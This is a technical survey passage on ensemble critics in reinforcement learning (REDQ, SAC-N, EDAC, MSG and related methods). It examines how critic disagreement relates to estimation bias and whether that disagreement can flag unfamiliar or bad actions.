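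To find out why REDQ learned faster, the REDQ paper compares it with two other algorithms run in the same code. SAC-20 is SAC with twenty updates per step, so it takes a minimum in the target but has no large ensemble. AVG has the ensemble but uses a plain average in the target. REDQ learned much faster than both. SAC-20 did badly on Ant and Humanoid, where its bias fluctuated during training, and AVG did better on both. On Ant, SAC improved slightly with five or ten updates per step and became much worse with twenty, while REDQ did best with twenty.

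In REDQ's experiments on Ant, going from two critics to fifteen generally made the bias steadier and the returns higher, and five critics already helped a great deal. Increasing M, the number of critics drawn for each update, lowered the average bias, as the theorem predicts, until the estimates became so low that the agent struggled to learn. M = 2 worked best overall. Fixing five pairs of critics in advance and drawing one pair per update worked about as well as drawing pairs freely.

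Maxmin, which takes the minimum of the whole ensemble, failed on Ant with more than three critics. Its estimates became strongly negative, the error built up from update to update, and training became unstable. Lan and colleagues had tried up to nine critics on games with a few discrete actions, where Maxmin performed well. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the continuous actions in MuJoCo, where negative bias accumulates quickly. (In offline learning, a designer may want this pessimism, as the section on SAC-N and EDAC explains.)

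### Bias that varies is not disagreement

Chen and colleagues attribute much of REDQ's success to a low "std of bias", which is how much the error in the critics' average estimate varies across states and actions, not how much the critics disagree with each other. To measure it, they ran the current policy and recorded the return that followed each state and action. They subtracted this return from the average of the critics' estimates and divided by the absolute value of the average return. The mean of these errors shows whether the critics overestimate in general, and their standard deviation across all the visited states and actions is the std of bias.

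The spread is a standard deviation across critics for one state and action. Suppose two critics estimate three actions whose true returns are 10, 20 and 30:

| First critic | Second critic | Mean bias | Std of bias | Spread for each action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 19, 29 | 9, 19, 29 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 15, 25 | 13, 23, 33 | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| 14, 19, 24 | 14, 19, 24 | −1 | 4.1 | 0 |

In the second row, the critics disagree widely, but their average is off by the same amount everywhere. In the third, they agree perfectly but overvalue the worst action by 4 and undervalue the best by 6. REDQ's low standard deviation of bias is therefore possible even when the critics disagree widely, and it doesn't show that their disagreement tracks their errors.

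A uniform bias does little harm when choosing actions because it leaves their order unchanged. On Ant, AVG's mean bias was slightly closer to zero than REDQ's, but its bias was less uniform and it learned more slowly. The measurements cover only states and actions that the current policy visits, so they don't measure how accurate the critics are on unfamiliar actions, which an alarm has to detect.

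### Later ways of setting the correction

REDQ fixes the strength of its correction in advance. Several later methods adjust it, and their results also indicate how closely disagreement follows error.

*Adaptive Ensemble Q-learning* (Wang, Lin and Zhang, 2023) changes M during training. Its method, AdaEQ, periodically runs the agent and compares each critic's estimates with the returns the agent earns. It raises M if the errors vary by more than a set threshold and lowers it if they vary by less. On Hopper, Ant and Walker2d, AdaEQ kept the bias closer to zero than REDQ or plain averaging and earned higher returns, though with only three runs per task. AdaEQ does not use disagreement among the critics to decide when to change M.

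*Aggressive Q-Learning with Ensembles* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduces AQE, which drops the highest estimates and averages the rest. AQE gets 20 estimates from ten networks with two outputs each, and usually keeps the lowest 16. Its bias depends on both the number kept and the size of the ensemble. Late in training on five MuJoCo tasks, AQE's returns averaged 22% higher than REDQ's when the number kept was tuned for each task, and 11% higher when it was 16 throughout. On nine tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, the advantage was 3%. Keeping all 20 estimates, which is plain averaging, worked best on HalfCheetah, while keeping 10 worked best on Hopper.

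Werge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics*, learn the weight on disagreement during training. Their method, AEA, estimates the next action's value as

mean of the critics + κ × mean absolute difference between pairs of critics

With κ = −½, this target equals REDQ's target averaged over all pairs. AEA raises or lowers κ slightly at each update, depending on whether most targets in the batch are below or above the value estimates for the current actions. AEA also learns a separate weight for the actor.

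With ten critics, twenty updates per step and 300,000 environment steps, AEA had a higher final return than REDQ on 10 of 14 tasks. Many of the differences were small, such as 947 against 932 on Quadruped-walk, but on Hopper-stand AEA scored 935 and REDQ 109. SAC with the minimum of all ten critics scored 1 on Ant, compared with 4,828 for REDQ. This is consistent with the earlier failure of Maxmin. But on the MuJoCo Humanoid, SAC with this minimum did nearly as well as REDQ, so taking the minimum over many critics does not fail on every task.

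The learned weights matter for setting a threshold on disagreement because they show that the same amount of disagreement can accompany different amounts of bias in different tasks, or at different times in one task. In the targets, κ generally became negative, but its size differed between tasks and changed during training. In the theory, it settles at minus the average bias divided by the average disagreement. If the critics overestimate by 2 on average and differ by 4 on average, κ is −½. A single κ also corrects only the average bias. If all the critics overestimate an action by 2, it gets no correction because they agree on its value.

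The proof that AEA's target becomes unbiased assumes that the average gap between the current estimate and the uncorrected target is the same whether the critics disagree a lot or a little. An alarm based on critic disagreement could not rely on this assumption. The gaps could still be larger in both directions where disagreement is high, since positive and negative gaps can offset each other in the average, but the proof gives no reason to expect this.

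### Penalizing the spread directly

Ensemble Std, from Soffair and Katz (2026), in *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, uses the spread itself. It takes the lowest estimate and subtracts a further penalty:

y = r + γ[min Qᵢ(s′, a′) − α · spread(s′, a′)]

Here α sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the α in SAC. With two critics, the minimum equals the mean minus one spread, so the method subtracts (1 + α) times the spread from the mean. The five-critic example shows how strongly disagreement affects each rule's estimate.

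| Estimate of the next action's value | A (critics agree) | B (critics disagree) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| AQE, keeping the lowest four | 9.95 | 9.0 |
| REDQ, averaged over all pairs | 9.9 | 7.4 |
| Maxmin | 9.8 | 4.0 |
| Ensemble Std with α = 0.2 | 9.77 | 3.19 |

On six MuJoCo tasks, adding Ensemble Std with α = 0.2 raised returns by an average of 18.5% for TD3 and 18.8% for SAC. Returns fell in some cases, including SAC on Ant, which dropped from about 6,300 to 4,500. Soffair and Katz also ran REDQ, which scored 6.6% below TD3 and 0.5% above SAC. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' results, because REDQ's advantage is mainly early speed and these agents trained for a million steps. Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern on Hopper, where REDQ led SAC by 2,747 to 1,456 after 100,000 steps but trailed by 2,954 to 3,282 after a million.

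Soffair and Katz also tested the penalty in offline learning by adding it to TD3+BC. The best setting raised average returns by 11.8% on data from untrained agents, 4.3% on data from partly trained ones and 6.5% on data from experts. The larger gain on the poorest data suggests that the spread carries some information about unreliable targets. But no setting was best on all three kinds of data, and the experiments do not test whether a larger spread goes with a larger error on individual actions.

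They tracked the critics' spread during this training and found that the penalty reduced it, most of all on data from untrained agents. They interpret the fall as reduced uncertainty, but the dataset was fixed, so the critics had no new experience to learn from. The policy may have moved towards actions on which the critics already agreed, which would make it more cautious. Or the lower targets may simply have brought the critics' estimates closer together. An alarm threshold set on an ensemble trained with the penalty may not suit one trained without it.

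The simulated cheetah was an exception. With data from untrained agents, the spread was low with or without the penalty, yet the resulting policies scored only about 17 or 18, against roughly 80 with expert data. The critics' value estimates may have been accurate for those policies, but their agreement did not indicate that the policies were good.

### Errors that all the critics share

The theorems for REDQ assume that the critics err independently. If all the critics make the same +1 or −1 error about each action in the three-action example, their estimates are identical and taking the lowest changes nothing. The expected maximum stays at 0.75 for every M and N, and the spread is zero. Bias correction and a disagreement alarm both fail here because they depend on differences between critics.

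Real critics fall between these extremes. Suppose each critic's error has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors of any two critics have correlation ρ. The average of N critics then has an error variance of ρ + (1 − ρ)/N, and the expected square of the spread is (1 − ρ)(1 − 1/N). For ten critics:

| Correlation between critics' errors | Typical error of the average | Typical spread |
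|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.30 |

As the critics' errors become more correlated, their average becomes less accurate and their spread shrinks. At a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten critics is no more accurate than the average of two independent ones. Adding more critics would make the estimate of the spread more precise but would not reduce the error they share.

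The errors of REDQ's critics can be correlated because the critics learn from the same stored steps and train towards the same target. Werge and colleagues warn that a shared replay buffer can reduce an ensemble's effective size. If the shared target is 5 too high, all ten estimates move towards the same wrong value (the section on MSG examines how this affects the spread). Wang and colleagues acknowledge that errors are generally correlated in practice and that the theory for that case is not well understood.

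REDQ's benefits do not depend on having ten critics. In *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues (2021) replaced them with two critics that use dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, and layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside it on a steady scale. Their method, DroQ, learned about as fast as REDQ with similarly low bias, and each update took less than half the computing time. An agent can therefore have well-controlled bias but only two critics from which to compute a spread.

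Bias control helps a system that refuses actions with low estimated value, because such a system needs roughly accurate estimates. It helps less with deciding whether to trust a particular estimate. Chen et al. and AdaEQ compare estimates with earned returns, which can reveal an error that all the critics share. But the returns arrive only after the agent has acted, too late to refuse the action.

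## SAC-N and EDAC: pessimism towards unfamiliar actions

SAC-N is soft actor-critic with N critics instead of two, trained entirely on a fixed dataset. It values each action at the lowest of the N estimates, so disagreement among the critics lowers an action's value. EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic) adds a term that makes the critics disagree more about actions close to the recorded ones. An, Moon and colleagues (2021) introduced both methods in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*. They also compared the spread of the critics' estimates on recorded and random actions, which directly tests whether the spread identifies unfamiliar actions.

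### Why a fixed dataset makes unfamiliar actions dangerous

Offline reinforcement learning suits fields such as driving and health care, where trial and error can do serious damage. The critics learn only from recorded steps, but the Bellman target includes the estimate for a′, the action the current policy would take next, and a′ may not appear in the data.

Suppose the recorded actions in some state are all worth about 10. A critic extrapolates a value of 30 for an action that nobody took, whose true value is 0. The actor shifts towards that action because it has the highest score. The targets for earlier states now include the 30, so the estimates for those states rise too. An online agent would soon try the action, receive a poor reward and correct the estimate. An offline agent never gets that reward, so its policy keeps shifting towards the actions whose values are most overestimated.

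The effect is severe. D4RL, a standard set of offline tasks, scores policies on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert. In An and colleagues' runs, ordinary SAC scored 0.7 after training on a million recorded steps of an expert controlling hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A policy trained to imitate the recorded actions scored 107.7.

Most earlier remedies kept the policy close to the recorded actions, while CQL (conservative Q-learning) lowers the critics' estimates for actions outside the data. An and colleagues object that these methods discourage every unfamiliar action, including good ones whose values the critics could predict with confidence. They wanted a penalty that depends on that confidence.

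### The lowest of N estimates

SAC-N gets this penalty by extending clipped double Q-learning to the whole ensemble:

y = r + γ[min Q̄ⱼ(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′)], with the minimum over all N critics

All N critics train towards this y, and the actor is trained to choose actions whose lowest Q-estimate across the critics is high. Maxmin uses the same minimum, but it failed online on Ant because its estimates became too low. Offline, the designer wants low estimates for unfamiliar actions, since the agent has no safe way to learn more about them.

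The minimum behaves like a lower confidence bound. If the critics' estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, then

expected minimum ≈ m − Φ⁻¹( (N − π/8) / (N − π/4 + 1) ) · σ

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and π here is the number 3.14. The formula gives these multiples of σ:

| Critics | Multiple of σ subtracted |
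|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.56 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 500 | 3.03 |

(For two critics, the multiple is smaller than the one measured spread given in the section on REDQ, because two draws usually lie closer together than σ suggests.)

The penalty grows very slowly with ensemble size. Going from ten critics to 500 does not quite double it, and by the same formula, a penalty of four standard deviations would take about 19,000 critics. Adding critics therefore increases pessimism but takes much more computation. A designer who only wanted a larger penalty could keep ten critics and subtract three times their standard deviation from their mean. The errors of real critics are correlated, so the true penalties may differ from those in the table.

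### Recorded actions against random actions

An and colleagues tested whether the penalty falls on unfamiliar actions by training SAC-N with ten critics on halfcheetah-medium, a dataset from a partly trained running robot. For states in the dataset, they compared actions from the policy that had collected the data with actions drawn uniformly from the full range of possible actions. They measured the spread of the critics' estimates and the penalty, which is the gap between the mean and minimum estimates. Both were much larger for the random actions throughout training, and the two measures rose and fell together, as the formula predicts. Larger ensembles widened the difference in penalty between the two kinds of action.

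In a second experiment, on expert data from a two-legged walker, EDAC's critics had an average spread of 1.2 on actions from the data-collecting policy and 10.5 on random ones. Their average value estimate was 392, so even the larger spread was under 3% of it.

This is good evidence that the spread separates very unfamiliar actions from familiar ones, at least on average, but it is a weak test of whether the spread would work as an alarm. Random torques are easy to tell apart from the data because they rarely resemble anything a competent walker would do. A trained policy's actions are harder to judge because they lie only a little way outside the data and the critics score them highly. The test also took all its states from the dataset, whereas a deployed agent may drift into unfamiliar ones. Because the test compared averages, some random actions may have had a spread as small as that of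 the recorded actions, and an AUROC would have revealed this overlap. The test also did not measure whether actions with a large spread led to worse outcomes.

### Why hopper needed 500 critics

Ten critics were enough on halfcheetah, but An and colleagues used 500 on hopper-medium. They traced the difference to the critics' gradients, which describe how each critic's estimate changes with the action.

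Suppose the critics agree exactly at a recorded action a, since training pulls them all towards the same target there. Let gⱼ be the gradient of critic j at a, and assume for simplicity that every gradient has length 1. Now move a distance k from a in some direction w. To a first approximation,

Qⱼ(s, a + kw) ≈ Q(s, a) + k⟨w, gⱼ⟩

where ⟨w, gⱼ⟩ is the slope of critic j in direction w. The first term is the same for every critic, so the disagreement comes entirely from the slopes:

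Var(Qⱼ(s, a + kw)) ≈ k² · wᵀ Var(gⱼ) w

The spread grows in proportion to the distance from the recorded action, at a rate that depends on how much the critics' slopes differ in that direction. If all the critics have the same slope, the spread stays near zero however many critics there are.

For example, two ensembles of three critics each might evaluate an action made up of two torques. In the first ensemble, the critics' gradients nearly coincide, at (0.995, 0.1), (1, 0) and (0.995, −0.1). In the second, they point in three evenly spaced directions. The table shows how the estimates change when the action moves by 0.5.

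| Move | Ensemble | Change in mean | Spread | Change in minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the first torque | Aligned | +0.50 | 0.001 | +0.50 |
| Raise the first torque | Evenly spaced | 0 | 0.35 | −0.25 |
| Raise the second torque | Aligned | 0 | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Raise the second torque | Evenly spaced | 0 | 0.35 | −0.43 |

An actor trained on the aligned critics will raise the first torque, because doing so raises the minimum Q-value and the critics' disagreement lowers it by almost nothing. If the critics are wrong about that direction, they share the error, so taking the minimum does not correct it. The evenly spaced critics penalize every move away from the data.

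An and colleagues turn this into a bound, their Proposition 1. Suppose the cosine similarity between any two critics' gradients is at least 1 − ε, where 1 means identical directions. Then in the direction where the critics vary least,

Var(Qⱼ(s, a + kw)) ≤ (1/d) · ((N − 1)/N) · k²ε

where d is the number of dimensions of the action. The proof first adds up the variance of the gradients over all dimensions. For gradients of length 1 this total equals 1 − |ḡ|², where ḡ is the average gradient. Gradients that nearly coincide have an average almost as long as themselves, so the total is at most ε(N − 1)/N. The least varied of the d directions cannot have more than an equal share of that total, which gives the factor 1/d.

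Adding critics hardly changes this bound, since the factor (N − 1)/N rises only from 0.9 with ten critics to 0.998 with 500. Extra critics help if some slope differently from the rest, and among 500 randomly initialized critics a few presumably do. SAC-N uses the minimum estimate, so one such critic in each direction is enough to lower it, which may be why simply adding critics worked.

An and colleagues varied the number of critics, N, on hopper-medium and found that returns were poor when the critics' gradients were closely aligned. They measured alignment by the lowest similarity between any two critics' gradients, which tends to fall as N grows because there are more pairs. The correlation alone therefore doesn't prove that alignment caused the poor returns.

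### Forcing the critics apart

EDAC tests the explanation more directly, because it changes the gradients while leaving the number of critics alone. Ideally it would maximize the variance in the least varied direction, but computing that at every update is expensive. It maximizes the total variance instead, by adding this term to the critics' usual squared error:

η/(N − 1) · Σ cos(gᵢ, gⱼ), summed over all pairs of different critics

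EDAC takes the gradients at recorded actions, and η sets how strongly it pushes them apart. At η = 0, EDAC reduces to SAC-N. If the term works as intended, the gradients spread evenly over all directions, and with enough critics their variance is then about the same in every direction. The amount of computation grows only linearly with N, because the sum over pairs can be computed from the sum of the gradients.

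With 50 critics on hopper, the D4RL scores for different values of η were:

| Source of the data | η = 0 | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 25.3 | 9.3 | 6.7 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Partly trained policy (medium) | 7.3 | 102.2 | 101.6 | 94.5 | 75.5 |
| Expert | 2.3 | 110.3 | 110.1 | 109.8 | 109.9 |
| Training history of the medium policy | 100.9 | 100.3 | 101.0 | 100.2 | 20.6 |

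On the medium and expert data, giving the gradient-diversity term a small weight η raised performance from near-total failure to expert level with the same number of critics. This strongly supports the gradient explanation. At η = 0, the actor had been trained to avoid disagreement and still failed, probably because it moved in directions where the critics agreed and were wrong. A refusal rule based on the spread of those same critics would probably have allowed its actions.

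Encouraging diversity among the critics did not always help. On random data it lowered the score at any strength, and on the training-history data η = 5 lowered the score drastically. Random data already covers a wide range of actions, so penalizing moves away from each recorded action may discard information that the critics have.

### Results and cost

The main comparison covers 18 D4RL datasets from three simulated robots, with four runs each. A "medium" policy performs about a third as well as an expert. The CQL scores are from An and colleagues' own runs.

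| Dataset | CQL | SAC-N | EDAC | Critics in SAC-N | Critics in EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah, medium | 46.9 | 67.5 | 65.9 | 10 | 10 |
| Hopper, medium | 61.9 | 100.3 | 101.6 | 500 | 50 |
| Hopper, random | 5.3 | 31.3 | 25.3 | 500 | 50 |
| Walker2d, medium | 79.5 | 87.9 | 92.5 | 20 | 10 |
| Walker2d, expert | 109.3 | 107.4 | 115.1 | 100 | 10 |
| Average of all 18 | 73.7 | 84.5 | 85.2 | | |

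The original CQL paper reports 86.6 for hopper-medium, so the advantage there may be smaller than it appears in the table. EDAC and SAC-N score about the same on average, and EDAC's main benefit is that it needs fewer critics. On hopper-medium, 1,000 updates took 44.1 seconds and 5.1 GB of memory with SAC-N's 500 critics, compared with 30.8 seconds and 1.8 GB for EDAC. CQL took 38.2 seconds and 1.4 GB.

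Both methods chose actions further from the recorded ones than CQL did, and on the medium data they did far better than the policies that had produced it. The critics' estimates for an unfamiliar action can therefore agree and be correct. A system that rejected every action unlike those in its data would have lost these gains.

The results were more uneven with a simulated robotic hand. Given only 5,000 recorded steps of people turning a pen, SAC-N scored 9.5, imitation scored 25.8 and EDAC scored 52.1. No method made much progress at hammering or moving a ball. SAC-N's results on the simpler robots may also depend on implementation details. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) lists hopper-medium scores of 40.8 for SAC-N and 101.7 for EDAC, taken from CORL, a separate library of offline methods.

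### When the minimum is too pessimistic

SAC-N takes the minimum over critics separately for each action, so it can value a policy lower than any single critic does. Suppose one critic assigns two actions values of 10 and 0, and another assigns them 0 and 10. A policy that picks each action half the time is worth 5 under either critic, but the minimum for each action is 0, so SAC-N values the policy at 0.

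Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, address this by treating the critics' estimates for all the actions in a state as one vector. Their method, ERSAC, defines a set of plausible vectors and uses the one worst for the current policy. They prove that the method is equivalent to SAC-N if the set is a box, which allows each action's value to vary independently. Their preferred set is an ellipsoid fitted to the mean and covariance of the critics, so it accounts for how the estimates for different actions vary together. It covers 90% of the critics, so a few outliers no longer determine the result.

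They tested it on tasks with a handful of discrete actions, scoring policies so that 100 matches an optimal or reference policy.

| Task and amount of data | SAC-N | ERSAC with 90% ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, 10 steps per state | 47 | 60 |
| RiverSwim, 1,000 steps per state | 99 | 100 |
| LunarLander, 1,000 steps | 69 | 97 |
| LunarLander, 100,000 steps | 98 | 104 |

The advantage is large when data is scarce and mostly disappears when it is plentiful. On a machine-replacement task, SAC-N was slightly ahead at the middle dataset size, 97 to 95. The RiverSwim results also support leaving out the outliers, since an ellipsoid that covered all the critics scored 55 with the least data. These scores measure how well the policies performed. Chenreddy and Delage did not test whether their sets detect bad actions better than the spread does.

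Excess pessimism can do much more damage when the agent learns online in a noisy environment. Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Disentangling aleatoric and epistemic risks in bus fleet control*, trained agents to decide how long buses should wait at stops to avoid bunching, using a simulator with random traffic and passenger arrivals. Their method, RE-SAC, penalizes both critic disagreement, which is meant to address epistemic uncertainty, and the size of the network weights, which is meant to address aleatoric uncertainty.

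With only the disagreement penalties kept, the critics' average estimate fell below −1,000,000 and the policy got worse. Over three runs, the average reward in the last 100 episodes was −926,000, compared with −504,000 for SAC and −435,000 for the full method with ten critics. One run was much worse than the other two. A simple rule that evens out the gaps between buses scored −437,000 in a single run, so a simple fallback controller can match the learned one.

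Zhang and Zheng at first concluded that the ensemble had wrongly treated traffic noise as missing data. In a later version, they call the collapse an observed failure and say it does not prove this mechanism. The form of the penalty may have contributed. As first described, it subtracts the variance, which quadruples when the spread doubles. If lower targets also made the critics differ more, each increase in the penalty could lead to another.

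In a more controlled experiment, ten critics shared one target. Replacing the minimum in that target with the mean improved returns in all three runs and changed the average error in the critics' estimates from −673 to +16. A large ensemble with a minimum target can thus make every estimate far too low in a noisy task, and a system that refuses actions with low estimated value would then refuse too many.

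### What the diversity weight does to a threshold

EDAC's critics disagree partly because the loss function rewards them for it. In the ideal case, where the gradients point evenly in all directions and have the same length g, the first-order formula gives

spread ≈ k · g / √d

for every direction. The spread is then a measure of distance from the recorded action, and a threshold on it refuses anything beyond a fixed distance. A step towards a fall and an equally long harmless step get the same spread.

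The true Q-function has only one gradient at each action, so perfectly accurate critics would all share it. EDAC pushes the critics' gradients apart even where they agree because they have learned the correct gradient from the data. This is a reasonable guard against shared mistakes, but it means the spread of their Q-values no longer measures how much the critics have left to learn. Training the critics towards one shared target makes the spread even harder to interpret, as the section on MSG explains.

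Larger disagreement is not necessarily more informative either. An and colleagues also tried rewarding the critics directly for a high variance on recorded actions, using expert data from the walker:

| Method | Spread on recorded actions | Spread on random actions | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance reward, weight 100 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 20 |
| Variance reward, weight 200 | 10.6 | 15.1 | 368 |
| EDAC | 1.2 | 10.5 | 5236 |

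A threshold of 5 would fall between the two averages for EDAC but below both for the critics trained with a variance reward, so with those critics it would flag a typical recorded action. EDAC keeps the contrast because it pushes apart only the critics' gradients and leaves their values at recorded actions close to the targets.

EDAC's own weight, η, also varied widely, from 0, 1 or 5 for the walking and running robots to 10 for one pen-turning dataset and 1,000 for another. An and colleagues tuned it for return, and the best weight for return may not be the best for detecting bad actions. The weighted term is added to a squared error whose size depends on the reward units, so the same weight can have different effects in different tasks. A designer who changes η therefore has to set the alarm threshold again.

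UNIQ tries to put the spread on a common scale. It trains several networks to estimate the value of each state and sets aside 20% of the dataset. On those steps it measures how far the average estimate for a state lies from the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. It then divides the spread by the 90th percentile of these errors, q̂:

u(s) = spread(s) / q̂

UNIQ divides the ensemble's spread by q̂ to get u. This borrows from conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out errors to set bounds with a guaranteed coverage rate. If q̂ is 4, spreads of 2 and 6 become u values of 0.5 and 1.5. Both the spread and q̂ scale with the rewards, so u, unlike SUNRISE's weights, does not depend on the reward units. UNIQ learns more cautious values where u is high.

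The guarantee, however, covers only the held-out errors, not the spread. Upadhyay describes the division as a global rescaling that gives no guarantee for individual states. Because it divides every spread in a task by the same number, it does not change the ranking or the AUROC, so it cannot make the spread better at picking out bad cases within a task. It could help a designer carry a threshold from one task to another. It would probably not remove the effect of EDAC's weight, η, because η raises the disagreement away from the data while q̂ comes from recorded steps. UNIQ's spread concerns states, so it cannot tell a safe action from a dangerous one in the same state.

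On nine D4RL datasets, UNIQ averaged 85.2, compared with 81.6 for IQL, which it builds on, and 92.9 for EDAC. The benefit of the scaling itself is unclear. Upadhyay reports that removing it cut the score on one hopper dataset from 59.3 to 16.1, but the two runs also used different penalties on the spread. With the same penalty, the scores were 13.7 with scaling and 16.1 without. Averaged over four datasets, the version with scaling scored slightly higher, 48.0 to 45.2, with one run each.

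Where mistakes could cause serious harm, a designer may prefer to use disagreement only for ranking. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) ranks candidate treatments with an ensemble whose members each have two value outputs. It averages each output across the members and uses the gap between the two averages as a sign of uncertainty. The paper cautions that this gap is neither calibrated epistemic uncertainty nor "a clinical-safety probability".

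Another option is to measure how much the critics disagree about the difference in value between two actions. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) takes the variance of the critics' estimates of how much better the policy's action is than the recorded one. If three critics rate the proposed action at 100, 110 and 120, and the recorded one at 98, 108 and 118, the standard deviation for the proposed action is 8.2, which might trigger an alarm. Yet every critic rates it exactly 2 higher than the recorded one, so the variance of the differences is zero. Errors that a critic makes about both actions cancel out. In deployment there is no recorded action, but a fallback controller's action could replace it, and the disagreement would then bear directly on whether to hand over control. The measure would still miss an error that all the critics make about the proposed action alone.

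## MSG: why critics trained on a shared target can mislead

MSG (Model Standard-deviation Gradients) is an offline method in which each critic learns from its own estimate of future value, whereas in SAC, REDQ, SAC-N and EDAC all the critics train towards one combined target. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum argue in *Why So Pessimistic?* (2022) that a shared pessimistic target can turn a penalty for uncertainty into a bonus. Their algebra is about value estimates, but it also shows which kinds of uncertainty the critics' spread can contain, and so what an alarm based on that spread would miss.

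### A familiar action that leads somewhere unfamiliar

Suppose an agent is about to take an action that appears in the data with a reward of 1. The action leads to a state where the agent's next action does not appear in the data, and five critics value that next action at 2, 4, 10, 14 and 20. With γ = 0.9, the training rule determines what the critics learn about the familiar action:

| Training rule | Targets for the familiar action | Spread once the critics fit them |
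|---|---|---|
| Independent targets | 2.8, 4.6, 10, 13.6, 19 | 5.9 |
| Shared target, mean | 10 for every critic | 0 |
| Shared target, minimum | 2.8 for every critic | 0 |

If the next action actually leads to a crash worth −50, the familiar action is worth −44, and all the estimates are far too high. Critics trained on a shared target agree on a wrong value for the familiar action, while critics trained on independent targets at least disagree about it.

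### Theorem 3.1

Ghasemipour and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 describes what happens when critics repeat this kind of update many times. It assumes a fixed policy and infinitely wide networks that differ only in their random starting weights. At infinite width, a network's estimates respond linearly to its targets, and every critic responds in the same way. A matrix C describes this response, with a column for each recorded action and a row for each action the policy would take next. Each entry is how much the estimate for the next action rises when the target for the recorded action rises by 1.

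Let eᵢ be critic i's local errors, the part of its random starting values that remains at the next actions after it has fitted the data once. Let R be the recorded rewards, and let

B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + … + γᵗCᵗ

add up the effects that travel back from later steps. After many rounds of training, the mean of the critics minus one spread is

- with independent targets: BCR − √E[(B eᵢ)²]
- with a shared target: BCR − B √E[eᵢ²]

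E is the average over random starting weights, and the squares and roots apply to each entry separately. Both formulas omit a term that shrinks to zero as training continues if γ‖C‖ < 1. This condition keeps the estimates from growing without limit.

BCR is the estimate without pessimism, so the two rules differ only in the penalty. With independent targets, each critic's errors propagate through future steps before the spread is computed. The penalty is then a standard deviation, which cannot be negative, so it can only lower the estimate. With a shared target, the spread is computed at each step before it propagates. If B has negative entries, the resulting penalty can be negative and raise the estimate.

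Negative entries arise from ordinary extrapolation. A straight line through (1, y₁) and (2, y₂) predicts 2y₁ − y₂ at x = 0, so raising y₂ by 1 lowers that prediction by 1.

A small example has two next actions, point 1 and point 2, with local spreads of 1 and 3 and independent errors. The discounted link from point 1 to point 2 is −0.5, so raising the estimate at point 2 by 1 lowers the estimate at point 1 by 0.5. There are no other links.

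With a shared target, training subtracts the spread of 3 at point 2, which raises the estimate at point 1 by 1.5 through the negative link. Subtracting point 1's own spread of 1 leaves a net change of +0.5, a bonus for uncertainty. With independent targets, critic i's error at point 1 is its local error minus half its error at point 2. The standard deviation of this error is √(1² + 0.5² × 3²) = 1.80, so the estimate falls by 1.80.

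| Link from point 1 to point 2 | Change at point 1, shared target | Change at point 1, independent targets |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +0.5 | −1.80 |
| +0.5 | −2.5 | −1.80 |

The second row shows the opposite problem, in which a shared pessimistic target can be far too cautious rather than too optimistic. When no entry of B is negative, the shared penalty is at least as large as the independent one, because spreads add up in full while independent errors partly cancel. If every step adds a local spread of 1, the errors are independent and γ is 0.99, then over a long chain the shared penalty approaches 100 and the independent penalty about 7.

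Independent targets do not guarantee a cautious estimate either. They keep the estimate at or below the critics' mean, but that mean can be far above the true value, as in the crash example.

### How often the penalty becomes a bonus

To check that the reversal can happen outside a hand-picked example, Ghasemipour and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems, each with 25 recorded steps, 30-dimensional states and actions, and γ = 0.5. They used linear critics, for which the theorem's formulas also hold, and discarded runs in which the estimates could have diverged. In 221 runs, the shared target gave a bonus to at least one next action.

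This shows that the reversal can occur without a carefully built example, but it is weak evidence of how common the reversal is in practice. The states and rewards were random numbers with no structure for a critic to learn, and a run counted if even one action out of 25 was affected.

In a second, more structured toy problem, an agent moves along a line from −1 to 1 and earns a reward near the right-hand end. Ghasemipour and colleagues removed all data from the middle third of the line, then trained 64 critics to evaluate a policy that always moves right. A good uncertainty estimate should be small to the right of the gap and large to the left of it, even where there is plenty of data, because the policy still has to cross the gap. Independent targets produced this pattern, but shared targets gave similar lower bounds, so the flaw in shared targets did no visible harm here.

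On the same problem, widening the networks from 32 to 32,768 units made the spread very small under the weight scaling that the theorem assumes. Under another scaling, which lets wide networks learn features from the data, the spread kept its useful pattern. The paper gives no rigorous explanation for the difference, so the theorem is better evidence about the order of the two operations than about the size of the spread in a real network.

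### How MSG works

MSG trains N separate critics and one actor on a fixed dataset.

1. The system draws a batch of recorded steps, and the actor picks a next action a′ for each.
2. Critic i computes its own target, yᵢ = r + γQ̄ᵢ(s′, a′), from its own slowly updated copy.
3. Each critic moves towards its target. An optional extra term, borrowed from CQL, lowers its estimates for the actor's actions and raises them for recorded ones.
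4. The actor trains towards actions with a high value of Q̄(s, a) + β · spread(s, a), where Q̄ is the mean of the critics and β is negative.

In the D4RL experiments, β was −4 or −8, so the actor subtracted four or eight standard deviations from the critics' mean. By the formula in the section on SAC-N, taking the minimum of even 500 critics subtracts only about three.

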